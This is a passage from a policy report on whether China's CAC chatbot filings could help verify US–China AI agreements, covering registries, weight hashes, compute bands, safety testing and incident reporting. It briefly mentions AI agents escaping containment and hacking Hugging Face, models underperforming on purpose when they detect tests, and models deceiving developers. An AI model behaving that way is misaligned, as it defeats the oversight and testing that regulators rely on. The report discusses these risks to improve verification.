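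If a filed chatbot violated an agreement, Beijing could hardly say that it had never heard of the company or had no power over it. The filings would also make it easier for the United States to hold the Chinese government responsible, provided that American officials had found the violation by some other means.

Domestic rules can also reveal a government's intentions. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* argues that China's appeals for cooperation would be more credible if it passed binding rules at least as strong as SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI safety. The reasoning is that a government that burdens its own companies for the sake of safety probably cares about safety. The existing filings do burden companies, but the Party has its own reasons to control what chatbots say about politics. The filings are therefore little evidence of whether the Party would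 accept similar burdens to keep a promise about weapons or loss of control.

Compliance requires both the will and the ability to keep a promise:

chance of compliance = chance that Beijing is willing × chance that it is able, if willing

Suppose an American analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Beijing is willing to keep a promise about public chatbots, and a 60 per cent chance that it could make companies obey. The estimated chance of compliance is then 30 per cent. If the filings lead the analyst to raise the second figure to 95 per cent, the estimate rises to about 48 per cent. Further evidence of Beijing's power over companies could not raise it above 50 per cent, because the chance that Beijing is willing would still be 50 per cent. An analyst who had always assumed that Beijing could control its companies would barely change the estimate after reading the filings.

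The same power can help a government cheat. An office that can require a company to file could also tell it not to, or accept its filing and leave it out of the published table. Baker and colleagues note that whistleblower programmes depend on how many people share a secret and how loyal they are, and a government with firm control over its companies may keep those people quiet more easily. Honest and dishonest governments would both have reason to maintain a system like the CAC's, so its existence is poor evidence of whether a government is honest.

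The filings aren't even evidence that Beijing could keep a promise about the state's own conduct. Its power to delay a start-up's chatbot has no bearing on whether it can control how its officers use AI in a crisis. The CAC is an office of the Party, and the Party's leader also commands the armed forces. If he let a machine make a decision he had promised to leave to humans, the CAC would have no authority to stop him and no reason to record it.

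## What would make the filings more useful for verification

Companies already comply with the CAC's filing system, so China could make its records more useful to foreign governments by adding information to them. Researchers and lawmakers elsewhere have proposed or adopted most of the additions that would help, though not with China's filings in mind. Applying their ideas to the CAC's tables is therefore an inference. Predictions of Beijing's reaction are also inferences, based on its interests rather than official statements.

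### Two designs for a registry

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023), a Carnegie Endowment commentary, proposed an American registry. Developers of models slightly more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, would have to describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known abilities to a secure government office. The office would protect trade secrets and wouldn't receive the model itself. Deploying or using an unregistered large model would be illegal.

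McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, worked out a fuller design, with Hadfield among the authors. A developer would register a model before the public could use it. The government would keep the entries confidential, except for a search page where customers could check that a model was registered. Businesses that used unregistered models would face fines, as would the developers. McKernon and colleagues suggest, as an example, that a model should qualify if it meets any of these thresholds:

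- 10²⁶ operations in training
- 10¹⁴ tokens of training data
- 10¹² parameters active at once
- 10²³ operations, if developers trained it mainly on data about a high-risk field such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or if it makes such a field easier to enter

These thresholds would keep the registry short, but they could miss important models. DeepSeek reported that V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual shortcut puts its main training run at:

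6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

V3's training compute was about a thirtieth of the general threshold, and the model is also well below the limits for data and active parameters. DeepSeek built R1 on top of V3, so neither model would have qualified unless someone had shown that it was dangerous in a high-risk field. China's filings included DeepSeek because they have no threshold. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that officials would have to keep revising the thresholds as training became more efficient.

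Both proposals present registration as lighter than a licence. But Hadfield and colleagues would let the government remove a model from the registry if its developer had disclosed too little or lied. Nobody could then legally use the model. An office with that power could come to act like a licensing authority, as the CAC did. The proposal reduces this risk by basing removal on the quality of the disclosure, regardless of what officials think of the product.

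The two proposals differ on whether developers should have to register models they haven't released. Hadfield and colleagues want governments to know who is training the most sophisticated models, and they don't limit registration to public releases. McKernon and colleagues would leave unreleased models out, though they accept that such a model could do harm, for instance if it escaped control during testing or someone stole its weights. They thought registration before release would burden developers and regulators too much. American drug companies do register earlier, before clinical trials begin.

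The table separates what others have published from the further steps inferred for China.

| Change to the filings | Published basis | Inferred for China |
|---|---|---|
| An entry for each version | McKernon and colleagues | Listing every version and marking those that officials tested |
| A fingerprint of the weights | Scher and Thiergart | Printing it in the public table |
| Training compute | McKernon and colleagues | Reporting it in broad bands |
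| Summaries of dangerous-capability tests | California's SB 53 | Having CAC reviewers repeat the tests |
| Confidential exchange | McKernon and colleagues | Exchanging fingerprints of files before the files themselves |
| Joint or third-party testing | California's laws on independent verifiers | Using testers from a third country |
| Incident reports linked to filing numbers | McKernon and colleagues; Pi and colleagues | Quoting the numbers in the US–China incident channel |

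### Versions and fingerprints

If the CAC listed each version of a model with its acceptance date, instead of one entry for a whole model family, outsiders could check whether a company launched a new version before officials accepted it.

Listing versions would cost little, but reviewing them all would be impractical. The developers of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi released ten models in 2025 under three entries. If every filed service changed that often, the CAC would face:

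1,245 × 10/3 ≈ 4,150 versions a year

This is about seven times the number of model filings the CAC now accepts in a year. Most services probably change less often than these three, but it would still need a way to decide which versions to review in full.

McKernon and colleagues suggest that developers submit full details only if a new version exceeds the best one in its family by about 20 per cent in size, training compute, data or the results of tests for dangerous abilities. Otherwise they would report only the new version's name. This rule would have worked badly for DeepSeek's R1, which was much better at reasoning than V3 but had the same number of parameters and took comparatively little extra compute to train. Only the tests could have triggered a full submission, and McKernon and colleagues wrote that reliable tests of this kind did not yet exist.

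The CAC could more simply list every model version and mark the ones officials had tested. Companies might object that the list revealed their plans, but the CAC could publish each entry on launch day. A dishonest company could still change a model without changing its name.

A fingerprint of the model's weights, known as a hash, would expose such a change. A hash is a short string that a fixed procedure calculates from a file, and the same file always produces the same string. Suppose a toy model has only four weights: 12, 7, 30 and 5. A very simple procedure multiplies each weight by its position, adds the results and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97:

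(1 × 12) + (2 × 7) + (3 × 30) + (4 × 5) = 136, which leaves 39

If the company changes the second weight from 7 to 8, the sum becomes 138 and the remainder 41, so anyone with the old hash would notice. But the company could cheat by raising the first weight by 2 and lowering the second by 1, which gives 136 and 39 again. Real procedures such as SHA-256 prevent this, because nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash. Even a tiny change also produces a completely different hash. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

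Outsiders could immediately use a published hash to check open-weight models by downloading the weights, calculating their hash and comparing it with the CAC's entry. With a published hash, the UK AI Security Institute could have checked whether the copy of Kimi K3 it tested was the version Moonshot had filed.

A closed model is harder to verify, since only the company can calculate the hash, and it could hash one file and run another in the app. Scher and Thiergart describe a solution that uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that can prove what it is running. It would hash the weights and the code that runs them, once during testing and again in use, and confirm that the results matched. They estimated that this was one to four years from being feasible, and were unsure whether existing AI chips could be made secure enough.

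Even a genuine hash identifies only one exact set of weights. If a company rounds the weights so that the model fits on a phone, the hash changes completely, though the model may behave almost the same. Each variant would therefore need its own hash. A hash also contains no information about what the model can do or which filters surround it.

Companies would have little reason to object to a published hash, because nobody could use it to reconstruct the weights. The protected hardware would be more contentious, because the Chinese government would hardly trust American-designed security features in Chinese data centres, and the US government would be just as wary of Chinese-designed ones.

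### Training compute

If filings included the amount of compute used in training, outsiders could see which models came from very large training runs. They could check the figure for an open-weight model against an estimate based on its parameter count and the amount of training data the developer reports, but for a closed model they would have to rely on what the company says.

A stronger check would require access to the training records. Baker and colleagues cite an experimental method that Choi and colleagues published in 2023 for verifying a "training transcript", a record of how a developer trained a model. Scher and Thiergart suggest repeating parts of the training run and comparing the hash of the resulting weights with that of the model in use. To do this, inspectors would need the training data and many chips of their own. A company would be reluctant to give a foreign government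 access to its training records or its training data.

Companies could report their training compute with almost no effort, but Beijing has a strong reason to refuse. A company's training compute is a clue to how many advanced chips it has, and the United States restricts exports of such chips to China. Hadfield et al. and McKernon et al. both mention enforcing export controls as a use for a registry, so a Chinese official could cite American proposals as grounds for suspicion.

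Reporting training compute in broad bands, such as below 10²⁵ operations, between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, and above 10²⁶, might be easier to accept than reporting exact figures. The bands would show whether a training run exceeded a treaty threshold without revealing how many chips a company has. Neither an exact figure nor a band would give advance warning of a run, because companies file after training. A threshold would also miss models like DeepSeek-V3 that achieve a lot with less compute.

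California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets its threshold for covered models at more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to its definitions every year and, in doing so, to consider whether people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered.

### Tests for dangerous abilities

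SB 53 also offers an example of how to report safety tests. When a developer with annual revenue above $500 million releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risks, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

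A similar summary in China's filings could give the version tested, the tester, the topics covered and the result. Foreign specialists could then try comparable questions on the public product. If a company reported that its chatbot refused 99 per cent of requests for help with pathogens, and the specialists found that it refused only 80 per cent of 500 requests, chance couldn't explain the gap. The company might have used easier questions, so the comparison would justify an inquiry but wouldn't prove that the company lied.

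Scher and Thiergart write that self-reported results alone provide "very little confidence". The CAC is well placed to check such results, because companies already give its reviewers test accounts, including some without the moderation layer. If the reviewers repeated a sample of the dangerous-capability tests, China would have an official pre-release check, which SB 53 doesn't provide. Even so, neither government could rule out that a model had detected the test and performed below its ability.

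This change would be more burdensome than adding a field, because the CAC would need biologists, chemists and security specialists, and smaller companies would wait longer for approval. McKernon and colleagues add two objections that apply in any country. Criminals could learn from detailed results how to misuse a model, and weak tests could encourage "safety-washing", in which the public trusts a product because it passed a test that couldn't detect the danger. They would therefore make developers report the tests they have run, without yet requiring particular ones.

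Independent testers would make the filings more credible. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes two recently signed California laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. A state report in November 2026 went further and recommended compulsory independent testing during training, development and deployment, but this is still a proposal.

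China and the United States could let testers from a third country examine selected models. The testers could use hashes to confirm which version they had received. Baker and colleagues survey methods that could protect secrets during such an audit, including zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. The testers could check closed models, but only those a government presented to them.

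Beijing could reasonably see foreign testing of an unreleased product as an intrusion into its regulation. It would be especially sensitive about tests of political censorship, so an agreement would have to limit testing to subjects such as weapons and hacking. Washington would worry that Chinese specialists could learn how to carry out an attack from the choice of questions or from access to an American model.

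### Confidential exchange and incident reports

McKernon and colleagues want governments to keep most registry entries secret at home but to share some information across borders. Their example is the IAEA's database of nuclear material, which is open mainly to the agency's authorised staff and its member states. If Beijing and Washington exchanged the confidential parts of their AI records, each could see who was responsible for a product and compare the company's description with the product itself. But officials could remove embarrassing details before handing over a file.

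Hashing could be an inexpensive way to deter anyone from altering a filing after it is submitted. When a company filed, the CAC would give Washington only the hash of the complete file. If a dispute arose a year later, Chinese officials would show the file to agreed inspectors, who would calculate the hash again. A match would prove that nobody had altered the file in the meantime. To stop the Americans from guessing the file's contents, the CAC would add a long random string before hashing. Without that string, an American who knew everything in a form except one yes-or-no answer could hash both possible versions and see which matched.

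The method can't detect a lie that was in the file from the start. Beijing could also refuse to open the file, but Washington would know it had refused. SB 53 has a comparable rule for companies. They may remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, but they must describe and justify what they removed, as far as secrecy permits, and keep the full information for five years.

Incident reports would add information about what happens after a model's release. Pi and colleagues and McKernon and colleagues both suggest linking a registry to such reports so that officials can trace harm to a particular model. McKernon and colleagues describe how the US Food and Drug Administration gives medical devices unique identifiers and collects reports of harm. If Chinese companies had to report serious incidents with the model's filing number, officials could see whether one model, or everything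 built on it, repeatedly caused harm. The two governments could use the same numbers in the incident channel they agreed in September 2026.

The value of incident reporting would depend largely on how an incident is defined. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Yet when OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, the state said that the event fell below the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law's definitions help explain this, because most of its categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers models that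 deceive their developers in a way that materially increases such a risk.

A Chinese rule that copied these definitions would miss most warning signs. A broader rule could cover any unauthorised access to an outside system, even if nobody was hurt. Companies would object to the paperwork and the bad publicity, and the Chinese government would hesitate to give the US government written evidence that a Chinese model had attacked someone. American officials would suspect that the worst cases were missing, and the reports alone couldn't prove them wrong. Reports of incidents involving downloaded weights might also lack a filing number.

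### Records in the United States, Europe and Britain

Other governments also keep records of AI systems, but they divide them differently between the public and officials.

| Record | Systems covered | Open to the public | For officials only | Official review before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's model filings | Generative AI services for the mainland public | Name, company, place, filing number | Self-assessment, data sources, test accounts | Yes |
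| California's SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Safety framework, report on each new model | Incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use | No |
| US federal framework | Models with advanced cyber abilities, if the developer takes part | No regular publication | Access to the model for up to 30 days | Yes, officially voluntary |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models on the EU market | Summary of training content | Technical documents on request | No |
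| Britain's register | Algorithmic tools of central government | Basic and detailed descriptions | No separate tier | No |

SB 53 covers companies' internal use of frontier models, which China's filings omit. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months. The companies write these summaries and the public can't read them, but they give the office some information about models that may never reach the market. None of the seven changes would do this in China, because they would add information only about systems that companies already have to file, so Beijing would have to change who must file.

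New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's SB 53, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to manage and disclose risks while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. It also says California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. California requires more relevant public reports than China does, but the CAC has more practice examining products.

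The federal system resembles China's more closely. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. The order says it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only".

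CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the Trump administration finalised its framework for testing AI models in August but had not published it by 10 September. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, wrote that the companies that had read the rules were the big ones, while open-source developers had largely been left out. After the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued, the government released 132 pages of records in September, which Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, considered a very partial disclosure. In November the administration declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

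China publishes its test standard, including the pass marks, and a list of the services it has accepted. The American order doesn't provide for publishing either. The US government has a better reason to keep information about cyberattacks secret than China has for most of its filing fields, but that doesn't explain why the general rules of the American framework must be secret too.

The EU's AI Act requires documents that would be more useful for verification than either of the Chinese records. Under Article 53 and Annex XI, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documents on a model's architecture, number of parameters, training data and training compute, and give them to the authorities on request. The public gets only a summary of the training content. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and its provider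 must then notify the European Commission. Article 55 also requires these providers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, as McKernon and colleagues note.

These duties apply to Chinese companies that offer models in the EU, so European officials could obtain figures that the CAC may not collect. But the Act exempts many open-source models from the technical documentation requirements unless they pose systemic risk. V3's training used about a third of the compute at which the Act presumes such risk, according to the estimate above.

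Britain's register of government algorithms publishes more than China's but, unlike China's, involves no official review. Pi and colleagues found fewer than ten registered tools in 2022 and about eighty in 2025, after the government made registration compulsory for central departments. A department that doesn't register a tool can still use it and faces no formal penalty. A House of Lords committee said the register would need regular review and some kind of penalty to stay reliable.

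Publication can partly make up for the lack of review. Anyone could notice that the police record on domestic abuse lacked an impact assessment, and campaigners have used entries in the register to investigate how the government uses algorithms. China's public entries contain too few promises for outsiders to catch a company breaking one. But publication alone doesn't keep records accurate, and the same police record is out of date.

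### What the United States could offer

An agreement that opened only China's files would have little appeal to the Chinese government. China's regulator would in effect answer partly to a foreign government, while American agencies kept their own rules secret. Chinese companies would risk losing control of their dataset lists and technical descriptions, and they would have no remedy in Chinese courts if an American official leaked them. American companies would have the same fear about files sent to China, and American officials would worry that the Chinese files were false. Both sides therefore have reason to start with information that is useful but hard to misuse.

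The US government could offer a public list of the models that federal testers have examined, with each model's version, developer and test date. The list would correspond to the CAC's table and wouldn't reveal the classified tests. The two governments could then add hashes to both lists. SB 53 reports have less value in a negotiation because Chinese officials can already read them, but they show that American companies can publish safety information without revealing trade secrets.

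The United States could also promise not to use exchanged data to enforce export controls, but Beijing would have trouble believing this, particularly if the Department of Commerce held the data. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that the department could run an American registry, partly because it handles export controls. For an exchange with China, that role would be a reason to choose a different agency, or a neutral body that could confirm that hashes match without passing on the files.

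If Beijing refused, Washington could still collect some of the information itself. The CAC required Apple to file before offering its AI features in China, and an American registry could require the same of Chinese companies that want American customers. The companies would report directly to American officials and could lose access to the market if they lied. But Beijing could forbid them to answer, and the registry would miss any model they didn't offer in the United States.
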